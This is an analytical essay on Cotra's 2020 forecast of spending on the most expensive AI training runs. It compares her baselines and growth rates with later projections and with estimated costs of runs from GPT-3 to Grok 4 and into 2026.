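AlphaStar also affected the other half of the model, the estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs. Cotra argued that if AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model, because $1 million is very little to pay for something so profitable. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to about zero. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. The adjustment removed about 30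 percent of the probability under the hypothesis based on the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and about 10 percent under the brain-size hypothesis that requires the least computation. A baseline of $2 million or $3 million would hardly have changed this, because the cut-offs are in FLOP and the argument depends only on the run being cheap.

### The trend in "AI and Compute"

Cotra's evidence for fast growth was OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute". It found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is roughly tenfold growth each year. Between 1959 and 2012, the doubling time had been about two years. Better chips explained some of the increase, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, so the growth in computation was also evidence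 about spending.

OpenAI gave reasons to expect the trend to continue. New companies were designing chips for AI, and researchers could combine several recent methods for spreading a run over more hardware. Companies could also repurpose the chips they used for running finished models, which far outnumbered those used for training new ones. But OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency. It concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2025.

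Carey warned in July 2018 that experiments growing at that rate would quickly become unaffordable. Hadshar reports that one team in the 2022 tournament cited this warning and put the cost of staying on the trend at $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. *AI and Compute*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked at the supply of chips instead. It assumed that about 35 million accelerators reached data centers each year, which is probably a large overestimate. Even with that supply, by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend line would have needed every GPU in every data center for three years. An error in the supply figure would barely change that date, because compute on the trend line doubles in a few months.

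The trend had broken by the time Cotra was writing. The 2021 post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. It estimated that a training run that kept up with the trend would have needed about 100 times as much computation as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The factor of 100 seems low, since falling nine doublings behind means a factor of about 500. The post may have measured from a trend line that passed below AlphaGo Zero, which was exceptionally large for its year.

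Cotra didn't extend OpenAI's trend at full speed, though. OpenAI measured computation, and she needed dollars. Because a dollar buys more computation every year, spending grows more slowly than computation does. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or 0.4 doublings a year, so the growth in spending is the growth in computation minus 0.4 doublings a year. The table starts every row from $1 million at the beginning of 2020:

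| Source of the growth rate | Doubling time of spending | Spending at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: computation doubles every 3.4 months | 3.8 months | $51 billion |
| Cotra: spending doubles every 6 months | 6 months | $1 billion |
| Later analysis: computation doubles every 6 months | 7.5 months | $260 million |
| Epoch AI, all systems | 7.4 months | $280 million |
| Epoch AI, large-scale systems | 18 months | $10 million |

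The third row uses a doubling time that Hadshar cites from a later analysis with more data. That doubling time is for computation, not spending, so its similarity to Cotra's six months does not confirm her figure. Converted into dollars, it supports her conservative $300 million rather than her $1 billion.

Epoch AI's 2023 study measured the growth in dollars directly. Across all the systems it covered, the cost of a training run roughly tripled each year (0.49 orders of magnitude), which gives almost the same result. Among large-scale systems since September 2015, the cost grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.4. Even at 0.4, the cost would rise from $1 million to only $100 million in five years.

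The large-scale systems are more relevant to a forecast of the most expensive run, but AlphaGo Zero distorts that estimate as well. It was an unusually large run, so it makes OpenAI's trend look steeper because it came at the end of the period, and Epoch AI's look flatter because it came near the beginning. The true rate for the largest runs was probably between the last two rows and Cotra's figure. A billion dollars was a defensible guess in 2020, but towards the high end of what the record supported.

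### From the final run to the whole project

Both the $1 million and the $1 billion cover only the final run. Cotra estimated that a project's total cost was then 10 to 100 times the cost of its final run. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 in the medium term, because developers would have a much stronger incentive to reduce it. The ratio of 10 to 100 implies that the AlphaStar project cost $10 million to $100 million.

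The few figures from the period are consistent with the decline Cotra expected. The estimates in *The Cost of Training NLP Models* imply a ratio of 20 for BERT and about 8 for the larger T5-11B, excluding salaries. For GPT-3, the amortized estimates suggest a ratio that was probably between 3 and 5, including salaries. These figures come from different methods and measure slightly different things, so they only suggest a decline. Still, GPT-3's ratio seems to have already been within the range Cotra expected for the future when she published.

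The ratio may have risen since then. The shares Denain and Wu found for final runs imply ratios of 4 to 10 at three developers. These ratios also exclude salaries, but they cover whole companies rather than single projects.

Whether a forecast of $1 billion for a final run is plausible depends on the ratio of the whole project's cost to the run's cost, more than is apparent from the report's headline numbers. At a ratio of 2, the project would cost $2 billion, which a large technology company could have afforded without much difficulty. At 10, it would cost $10 billion. Google's parent company was then spending about $26 billion a year on research and development, so the project would take about a tenth of that budget for four years. At 100, it would take nearly all of the budget for the same four years.

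### The corrections of 2022

Two years later Cotra decided that her figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar had been too low for 2020. Hadshar quotes the three reasons:

- The V100 was on its way out. Its successor, the A100, came out in late 2020, by Cotra's account, and was 2 to 3 times as powerful per dollar.
- Big companies paid 2 to 3 times less for computing than the rental price of $1 an hour.
- Utilization had improved from about a third to perhaps a half.

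The midpoints of the correction ranges multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. That raises the 2020 rate to almost 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. If the rate doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025, the figure Hadshar gives for Cotra's revised forecast.

Repricing the old runs at the new rate would be a mistake, because AlphaStar finished a year before the A100 came out, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s at about 22 percent utilization. Only the discount for big companies could apply to them. It would reduce AlphaStar's estimated cost from $1 million to about $400,000, close to the $460,000 from the depreciation method.

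The discount may be too large. It implies that a big company paid $0.33 to $0.50 an hour for a V100. By the depreciation method, the chip lost $0.51 in value every hour, before electricity, so a cloud provider renting out the chip at that price would have lost money.

Cotra changed the spending forecast much less than the hardware forecast. After a market downturn that hit technology companies especially hard, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report. The hardware correction more than made up for this. At the revised rate, $100 million in 2025 would buy about as much computation as $1 billion would in the original forecast.

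## How the starting figure changes projected spending

Cotra's spending forecast is an exponential curve with a ceiling. Spending on the most expensive run starts from a baseline and doubles every d years until it reaches 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP:

spending in year t = baseline × 2^((t − start year) ÷ d), or 1 percent of GDP if that is lower

In Cotra's actual model, spending growth slows gradually as spending nears the ceiling. According to Epoch AI, GDP growth becomes the main limit from around 2035. The simpler version is enough to show how each input affects projected spending.

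### Cotra's path after 2025

The forecast starts at $1 billion in 2025, a figure Cotra based on recent growth and company budgets. She expected growth to slow after that, because even well-funded laboratories would find it harder to raise money for runs costing more than $1 billion. Spending would double about every two years and reach $100 billion by 2040.

The $100 billion comes from Cotra's estimate of what one company could raise, and Hadshar quotes her reasoning. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Google's parent company each had more than $100 billion in cash, and the largest technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value to train a transformative model, and would probably be larger by 2040. She concluded that it could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project, including about $100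 billion on the final run. These two figures are most consistent if the project costs only two or three times as much as the run. At ten times, the top of the range she expected, the project would cost $1 trillion.

To set the ceiling, Cotra looked at the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP over five years (an average of 0.3 percent a year), and the Apollo program, which cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years (0.9 percent a year). A training run costing 1 percent of GDP would cost more than either project did in an average year. One percent of US GDP was $233 billion in 2021. At Cotra's assumed growth of 3 percent a year, it would be about $410 billion in 2040, four times her forecast for that year.

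Sources disagree about whether Cotra's doubling time for spending was two years or 2.5. She wrote two years in her report, but Cottier found 2.5 in her spreadsheet when he wrote Epoch AI's 2023 study, and thought it might be a later change. Hadshar, who worked from the spreadsheet, also gives 2.5, and Cotra agreed that it made sense to apply that figure from 2025 onwards. Spending in her report grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, which takes one doubling every 2.3 years. A doubling time of two years would give $181 billion in 2040, and 2.5 years would give $64 billion. Two years is therefore Cotra's rounded description of the path in her report, while 2.5 is the input in the spreadsheet that other people use. With the simple formula, spending reaches the ceiling in 2042 if it doubles every two years and in 2047 if it doubles every 2.5.

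### What a different baseline does

Rearranging the formula gives the date when spending reaches some amount X below the ceiling:

year = start year + d × log₂(X ÷ baseline)

If the cost of the largest training run doubles every d years, a starting figure k times as high moves the projected date for reaching any given cost d × log₂(k) years earlier. The shift is the same for a $100 million run as for a $100 billion run.

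The table applies this to three baselines that someone might have used in 2020: Cotra's $1 million for AlphaStar, Li's $4.6 million for GPT-3, and the $35 million often given for AlphaGo Zero. Each row starts at the beginning of 2020 and shows when spending would reach $1 billion.

| Baseline | Doubling every six months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | end of 2024 | end of 2039 |
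| $4.6 million | late 2023 (1.1 years earlier) | mid-2035 (4.4 years earlier) |
| $35 million | mid-2022 (2.6 years earlier) | late 2029 (10.3 years earlier) |

The $35 million is either the purchase price of the hardware or the result of a pricing mistake, so it is a poor baseline for the cost of a run. But even this 35-fold difference in the starting figure moves the projected date by less than three years if spending doubles every six months, though it moves it by a decade at the slower rate.

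The ceiling date moves slightly more than the formula gives, because GDP keeps growing. With a two-year doubling time, the higher GPT-3 figure would bring the date forward by 4.8 years instead of the formula's 4.4.

The projected dollar amount for a given year changes in proportion to the baseline, however fast spending grows. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimated the cost of a run on OpenAI's trend line by scaling up a GPT-3 cost of between $5 million and $12 million, so the resulting figure was at least as uncertain, in proportion, as the GPT-3 cost.

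An error in the doubling time has a larger effect over a longer period because it affects every doubling. Spending has to double almost 18 times to grow from $1 million to $233 billion. If each doubling takes nine months instead of six, spending reaches $233 billion about 4.5 years later. With a six-month doubling time, the starting figure would have to be almost 500 times too high to cause the same delay.

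Small differences in the estimated growth rate compound with each additional year. Fortune (2024) described this problem when it reported a later Epoch AI extrapolation in which the cost of a run reached $140 billion by 2030. Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla called the projection "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" and did not present it as his overall forecast.

### With $1 billion in 2025 held fixed

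The shifts in the table don't carry over directly to Cotra's model, because its formal starting point is the $1 billion in 2025. If that figure stays fixed, the cost of the largest run in 2020 has no effect on any later date. It only changes how fast spending has to grow in the five years before 2025:

| Baseline at the start of 2020 | Growth needed to reach $1 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|
| $1 million | doubling every 6 months (4 times a year) |
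| $4.6 million | doubling every 8 months (2.9 times a year) |
| $35 million | doubling every 12 months (2 times a year) |

A higher starting figure makes the projected $1 billion easier to believe. At Cotra's prices, GPT-3 cost about $3 million, so spending would have had to double about every seven months to reach $1 billion. That is close to the 7.4-month doubling time that Epoch AI later found across all the systems it studied. Starting from AlphaStar's cost would have required faster growth.

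But Cotra chose the $1 billion partly by extrapolating from AlphaStar, so she might have chosen a different figure if she had started from another run. The effect would have depended on what she thought would slow spending down. The next table assumes that spending doubles every six months at first and every two years later on. It gives the year, rounded to the nearest, in which a run would cost $100 billion:

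| Baseline at the start of 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 held fixed | Growth slows when a run costs $1 billion | Growth slows in 2025, whatever a run costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2038 | 2038 | 2038 |
| $4.6 million | 2038 | 2037 | 2034 |
| $35 million | 2038 | 2036 | 2028 |

In the last column, a modest difference in the baseline has a large effect. The higher baseline makes spending 4.6 times higher when growth slows, and spending from the lower baseline then takes more than four years to reach that level. However, Cotra expected a slowdown because runs above $1 billion would be hard to pay for, which fits the middle column better. Her argument from company budgets also limits how far a higher baseline could have raised the 2025 figure. Starting from $35 million, six-month doublings would lead to a $36 billion run in 2025, more than Google's parent company was spending on all its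 research and development in a year when she wrote. Choosing AlphaStar probably made a difference of a year or two at most.

### When pricing errors cancel

Cotra's model multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar to find how much computation a developer can afford. If the baseline is itself an estimate made from training compute, it contains the same conversion in reverse:

baseline = FLOP in the run ÷ FLOP per dollar

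Multiplying a run's estimated cost by the FLOP per dollar used to estimate it gives back the FLOP in the run. At Cotra and Davidson's rate of 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, AlphaStar's 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP cost $1.1 million. At 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, they cost about $3.2 million, roughly the list price of the run's TPUs. Either starting figure buys exactly one AlphaStar run, so an error in FLOP per dollar doesn't change the projected compute. This remains true as spending grows, provided both projections use the same growth rates.

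The assumed FLOP per dollar no longer cancels out once a forecast fixes spending in dollars. At the higher rate, $1 billion buys 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at the lower rate it buys a third as much. The same ratio applies to a budget of 1 percent of GDP. Cotra's forecast for 2025 also fixed a dollar amount, so her ninefold correction to FLOP per dollar in 2022 multiplied the computation that amount could buy by nine.

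Errors also don't cancel when the baseline and the conversion rate define cost differently. For example, multiplying the $35 million hardware price for AlphaGo Zero by Cotra and Davidson's rate gives 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13 times the compute the run used.

Even an error that doesn't cancel moves the forecast for transformative AI less than it moves the spending forecast. Computation gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it, so a developer with a smaller budget catches up sooner than spending growth alone would allow. The shift in the date is:

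log₂(k) ÷ (doublings per year in spending + FLOP per dollar + algorithmic efficiency)

With Cotra's inputs for the period after 2025, the three rates are about 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 doublings a year. The last rate assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, the middle of the range Epoch AI gives for her forecast. At these rates, a 4.6-fold error moves the date by 1.7 years instead of 4.4, and a 35-fold error moves it by 3.9 years instead of 10.3. These figures apply only while spending is below the ceiling.

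*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports later estimates that computation and algorithms together improved 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, the same errors would matter for only about 8 and 18 months. Alexander attributes most of the model's error to its forecast of algorithmic progress, which was about 30 percent a year, compared with 200 percent in the later estimates. An error of that size in a growth rate soon affects the forecast more than any plausible error in the price of AlphaStar.

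### Three rival projections

Other forecasters started from different figures and assumed different growth rates:

| Projection | Starting figure | Doubling time of spending | Reaches 1 percent of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2022 | $450 million at the end of 2021 | 3.4 months | 2024 |
| Epoch AI, trend for all systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 7.4 months | 2032 |
| Epoch AI, Cottier's best guess | $380 million in 2025 | 18 months | 2040 |
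| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | 2 years | 2042 |
| Epoch AI, trend for large-scale systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 18 months | 2047 |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | $35 million in 2024 | 8.4 years | about 2190 |

The Epoch AI dates are Cottier's own and assume a fixed ceiling of $233 billion. The dates for the other projections come from the simple formula, with a ceiling that grows with GDP. The order of the dates follows the doubling times much more closely than it follows the starting figures.

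CSET's $450 million is the projected cost of a hypothetical training run at the end of 2021. CSET researchers Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's trend in computation to that date, when the trend line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days for a single model. They priced this at about $450 per petaflop/s-day, the cost of renting Google's third-generation TPUs if they ran at full advertised speed. The trend line was already too high when GPT-3 came out, predicting a run of 20,000 petaflop/s-days, over five times what GPT-3 used.

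They deliberately chose a low price to avoid exaggerating how quickly costs were rising. It implies that GPT-3 cost $1.65 million, though they thought Li's estimate of $4.6 million was probably more accurate.

Cottier objected that $450 million was far too high for 2021. He was 70 percent confident that the most expensive run that year had cost less than $45 million. Lohn and Musser told him they had meant to show that the trend was unsustainable. They said this conclusion didn't depend much on the initial cost.

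CSET's trend line starts at $450 million for a single training run in 2021, and by June 2026 a run would cost as much as US GDP. Starting from $45 million instead would delay this by only 11 months. CSET found that even if a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, the date would slip only to May 2027. The trend therefore had to break soon at either starting cost. But $450 million was a poor guide to spending in any particular year, because a tenfold error in the starting figure makes every year's projected cost wrong by a factor of ten.

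### How the AlphaGo runs flatten the trend

Old cost estimates can also affect a forecast through its growth rate. Cottier started his projections from Minerva, a Google language model from June 2022 whose cost he estimated at $3.27 million, but he took the growth rate from a line fitted to the estimated costs of many earlier systems.

If spending grows from Minerva's cost at the rate for all systems (0.49 orders of magnitude a year), it reaches about $60 million at the start of 2025 and hits the ceiling in 2032. At the rate for large-scale systems (0.2 orders of magnitude a year), it hits the ceiling in 2047. Both projections start from the same run, so the 15-year gap comes entirely from the growth rate.

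Much of the difference comes from AlphaGo Zero and its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Master, whose high early costs flatten the large-scale line.

Cottier tested how much these programs affect the trend for all systems. He found growth of 0.44 orders of magnitude a year in data from September 2015 onwards, and 0.58 in data from late October 2017 onwards, after the last AlphaGo paper. With Minerva as the starting point, the faster rate would move the ceiling date from 2033 to about 2031. The test is imperfect because the later start also excludes other systems from those two years, and the uncertainty ranges of the two rates overlap. He didn't repeat it for the large-scale systems, where AlphaGo Zero probably has more influence because it is one of only 25.

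The two trends can't both continue for long. If Cottier's fitted lines are extended to 2030, an average system would cost $500 million and a large-scale one $80 million, even though large-scale systems should cost more. The lines cross around the end of 2026. This is a good reason to doubt the 2047 date, which assumes that the flatter line, for large-scale systems, holds for another two decades.

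Cottier's best guess was between the two. He raised the 2025 figure from $60 million to $380 million, mainly because he thought his method underestimated costs, but kept the slow growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. That gives 2040, with a 90 percent range from 2033 to 2062.

This date is close to Cotra's, but it only weakly confirms her forecast. Cottier adopted her ceiling, and he halved his initial growth estimate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year largely out of deference to her expectation of a slowdown. Without that deference, he would have started from $200 million and assumed growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. His projection would then have reached the ceiling in 2036, because the higher growth rate outweighs the lower starting figure.

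### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The lowest projection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Among its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accurate prediction. About 30 of them answered the questions on AI costs. Their median forecast for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million in computing. (Its match with the usual AlphaGo Zero figure seems to be a coincidence.)

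The forecast growth after 2024 is strikingly slow. Hadshar calculated a doubling time of 8.4 years from the medians for 2024 and 2050, so the median for 2050 must have been only about $300 million. Cotra had used that amount as her conservative alternative for 2025.

Many of the forecasters estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. Those with higher forecasts usually worked backwards from company budgets or the cost of national megaprojects, as Cotra had done. One team thought costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, noting that AlphaZero and Google's 2022 language model PaLM were in the same range. Another cited Li's $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3 as evidence that costs had flattened.

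At rental prices, it was reasonable to think that training costs had stagnated over the five years after 2017. AlphaGo Zero would have cost around $10 million, and the estimates for PaLM that Epoch AI lists run from $9.2 million to $23.1 million. But costs look flat over this period because the comparison starts with DeepMind's unusually large runs of 2017, which also flattened Cottier's trend. Comparing GPT-3 with PaLM would have shown costs rising.

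Unpublished runs could explain part of the gap between the tournament forecast and Cotra's. They counted under the tournament's rules, but the forecasters didn't mention them in their reasoning. If they cost 2 to 8 times as much as published runs, as Cotra guessed, the $35 million forecast would rise to between $70 million and $280 million, still well short of $1 billion. Hadshar found that the $35 million was already too low by 2023, based on published runs.

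Hadshar tested how much these disagreements mattered by putting the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, leaving Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI unchanged. The probability that a developer could afford that computation by 2050 fell from about 46 percent to 20 percent, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The median was about 2065 with the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs and after 2100 with their most conservative ones.

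The growth rate of spending after 2025 contributed most to the change. The second-largest factor was the price of computation, which the superforecasters expected to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but not by enough to make up for this.

The starting figures mattered less than the growth rates, even though $1 billion is 29 times $35 million. At the tournament's rate of growth, spending alone would take 41 years to close a 29-fold gap. In the full model, cheaper computation and better algorithms make up most of the difference, and with the superforecasters' own rates for those, the lower starting figure causes a delay of about five years. The tournament's slow growth in spending has a larger effect because the gap it creates keeps widening. By 2050 the tournament's spending has grown about eightfold since 2025, while Cotra's,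 doubling every 2.5 years, could have grown about 550-fold before reaching its ceiling.

The 2090 date comes from running Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, not from their own forecast of transformative AI. With those inputs, the model gives about a 35 percent chance that a developer could afford the necessary computation by 2070. The organizers also asked the superforecasters directly how likely transformative AI was by 2070, defined as world output growing more than 15 percent in a single year. Their median answer was 3.75 percent. Most of their doubt must therefore have come from something other than the cost of training runs.

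## Whether a billion-dollar training run arrived by 2025

No known final training run had cost $1 billion by the end of 2025. The highest published estimate is about $490 million, for xAI's language model Grok 4. That is about half of Cotra's $1 billion forecast, or about 40 percent after inflation, because her forecast was in 2020 dollars and US consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the next five years. The forecast came true early if cost is measured in other ways. In 2024, the hardware for a single run probably cost more than $1 billion, and one company's research computing cost about $5 billion.

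### The forecasts for 2020 and 2021

Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Known runs fell well short of both figures. GPT-3 was probably the most expensive run of 2020, and renting the chips for it would have cost only about $12 million even at Amazon's top rate.

A good candidate for 2021 is Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced that October. It has 530 billion parameters, and the companies trained it on 270 billion tokens with Nvidia's A100 chips. So:

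- 6 × 530 billion × 270 billion = 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP;
- at 35 percent of the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations per second, this takes 2.2 million chip-hours;
- at about $1 per chip-hour, roughly what the depreciation method gives for an A100 with its servers and network, the run cost a little over $2 million.

Renting the chips might have cost twice as much. The run would have cost $80 million only if each chip-hour cost $36, and at that rate 18 days of rent would have exceeded the chip's $15,000 price.

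Estimates of the cost of training Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, range from $9.2 million to $23.1 million. It may have been the first published language model to cost more than $20 million, but only if the highest estimate is right. Google made Minerva, which came out two months later, by training PaLM further on mathematical text. Cottier's estimate for Minerva is lower, $3.27 million, because it covers only the amortized cost of the chips. He recommended doubling it, which gives $6.5 million.

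Cotra's forecasts also covered unpublished runs, so they could still have been right. But no run of that size from 2020 or 2021 has become publicly known since.

### What GPT-4 cost

GPT-4 was the first run that clearly passed $20 million. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and published it the following March. Estimates of its cost differ by a factor of 20, depending on what they include:

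| What the figure covers | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud prices | $78 million |
| Amortized hardware for the whole project | $90 million |
| Whole project with staff | $140 million to $190 million |
| Hardware purchase plus about a year of running costs | about $500 million |
| Hardware purchase alone | $800 million |

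The cloud figure comes from Stanford's AI Index, and most of the others come from Cottier and colleagues. Their only dollar total for the project is "over $100 million". The range in the table is their $90 million divided by the share of project costs they attribute to hardware, 47 to 64 percent.

One analyst arrived at the $500 million figure in 2023 by counting the full price of the hardware toward GPT-4. The analyst reasoned that a developer can get low rental rates only by signing a contract for most of the chips' useful life, which is closer to buying the chips than renting them. The figure is a sensible measure of how much money a company needed to raise before it could compete with OpenAI, but a poor measure of what training GPT-4 itself cost, since OpenAI could train other models on the same chips afterwards.

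The wider count is oddly lower than the $800 million for hardware alone. The analyst put the hardware at roughly $500 million and checked the total against OpenAI's projected expenses for 2022, which included $416 million for computing and data. Cottier and colleagues consider their purchase estimates accurate to within a factor of two for models trained on GPUs, which gives a range of $400 million to $1.6 billion. That range includes the analyst's $500 million, but it also means the hardware for GPT-4 could have passed Cotra's threshold three years early.

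Cotra's $1 million figure for AlphaStar was a discounted rental price, so the fairest comparison is with the $78 million figure for GPT-4. If spending had doubled every six months from $1 million at the start of 2020, it would have reached $78 million in early 2023. GPT-4 reached that amount about half a year sooner. Cotra's interim forecast of $80 million by the end of 2021 was about eight months too early.

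In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. They were still submitting forecasts in October 2022, two months after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which cost more than $35 million even on the lowest estimate in the table. Their forecast was therefore probably too low when they made it, though they had no way to know about GPT-4.

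### From Gemini Ultra to Grok 4

Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, cost $191 million to train at cloud prices, according to the AI Index, but only $30 million by the amortized method. That makes it more than twice as expensive as GPT-4 by the first method and somewhat cheaper by the second. The estimates differ because Google makes its own chips cheaply but rents them out at a much higher price.

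In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. The largest run of 2024 that outsiders have been able to price is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September. Epoch AI estimated three inputs, each as a range with a 10 percent chance of being too high and a 10 percent chance of being too low:

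- 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips;
- 90 to 165 days;
- $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

Multiplying the middle values gives a cost of about $390 million. With every input at the top of its range, the run would have cost $1.19 billion, but if the errors are independent, the chance that it cost more than $1 billion is about 3 percent. Amodei may have known of a larger run, or he may have been including costs beyond the final run.

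Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. It calculated the cost first from rental rates of about $2 an hour and then from depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. In the older data, cost estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high as those based on amortized hardware, so by 2025 renting an H100 seems to have cost little more than owning one.

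Both methods use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement is no evidence that the number is right. Epoch AI inferred it from vague public statements by xAI about Grok 4 and its predecessor, and it may be too low. Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing that in 246 million hours would require running H100s at 57 percent of their 16-bit peak speed, well above the 35 percent that Epoch AI has assumed elsewhere. At 35 percent, the run would have taken 400 million hours and cost about $800 million, and at 28 percent it would have cost $1 billion. Alternatively, xAI could have used faster 8-bit arithmetic, which would require no extra hours. Grok 4's training run probably cost less than $1 billion, but the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

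The table compares these runs with the line behind Cotra's forecast:

| Year | $1 million in January 2020, doubling every six months (end of year) | Leading known run, at rental prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4 million | GPT-3, $4.6 million to $11.7 million |
| 2021 | $16 million | Megatron-Turing NLG, about $5 million |
| 2022 | $64 million | GPT-4, $78 million |
| 2023 | $256 million | Gemini Ultra, $191 million |
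| 2024 | $1.02 billion | GPT-4.5, about $390 million |
| 2025 | $1 billion (Cotra's forecast for the year) | Grok 4, about $490 million |

The line was more accurate than Cotra's interim forecasts, and it fit well until 2023, except in 2021. The actual figure for 2025 is between her conservative alternative of $300 million and her main forecast. In 2023, Cottier's best guess for 2025 was $380 million, which was closer than either of Cotra's figures.

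These runs were exceptional even among leading developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, used less computation in its final run than GPT-4.5 had. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI was getting more out of the later stages of training, and that market pressure left no time to scale those stages up further. OpenAI's spending on research computing still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

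### Spending in 2026

Estimates for individual runs are scarce for 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Ten times GPT-4's $40 million is $400 million, so the database had no billion-dollar run by then. But it has costs for only a small fraction of its models, and companies have become less willing to disclose what they use.

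Company accounts show much larger sums, but none is the cost of a single run. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI takes to mean all of its research computing. By the same account, Anthropic's total expenses were about $9.7 billion, including about $2.7 billion for the computing that serves customers. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, which covers future years and every use of the hardware.

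Budgets of this size could easily have covered a billion-dollar final run, which would take about 500 million H100-hours at $2 each. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and could supply those hours in two weeks.

Informal estimates put the largest runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the price per FLOP implied by the Grok 4 estimates, such a run would cost $1.3 billion. If a dollar bought 49 percent more computation than a year earlier, as Epoch AI's figures for chips suggest, the run would cost about $0.9 billion. So some developer has probably completed a billion-dollar run by now, or come close, but nobody has published an estimate that shows it.

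| Meaning of cost | When it passed $1 billion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, rented or amortized | not by the end of 2025 in any known case; possibly in 2026 | Grok 4, about $490 million |
| Whole project, with experiments and staff | probably 2024 or 2025 | GPT-4.5, about $860 million for computing alone |
| Purchase of one run's hardware | 2024 at the latest | GPT-4.5, at least $1.9 billion |
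| One company's research computing in a year | 2024 at the latest | OpenAI, about $5 billion |

The project figure multiplies the cost of the final run by 2.2 to allow for experiments, using the median from the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues. Adding $140 million in salaries would bring it above $1 billion. The hardware figure assumes 40,000 H100s, the low end of the range, at $24,000 each, and roughly doubles the price to include servers and networking. OpenAI rented these chips, so Microsoft and other owners paid for them.

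The $5 billion figure for OpenAI is uncertain. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research in 2024. The reports also relied on OpenAI's own projections for the last quarter. Even $3 billion, though, would be far above the threshold.

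### The measured growth rate

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of the largest runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. They fitted this trend to 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Using cloud prices gives almost the same factor, 2.5. Leaving out the models that Google trained on TPUs raises the factor to about 3.

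The trend reaches $1 billion around the start of 2027 if it is extended from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023. The growth rates at the ends of the 90 percent range give dates of early 2026 and late 2027. The choice of cost estimate matters about as much. Growth of 2.5 times a year from GPT-4's cost of $78 million at cloud prices reaches $1 billion around the end of 2025, which would have made Cotra's forecast almost exactly right.

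Epoch AI's later estimates of cost growth are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, give a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave 3.5 times a year, or a doubling every 6.6 months, which is close to the six months Cotra had assumed. Its other measurements imply a similar rate. It finds that training compute for leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar buys in chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first figure by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year.

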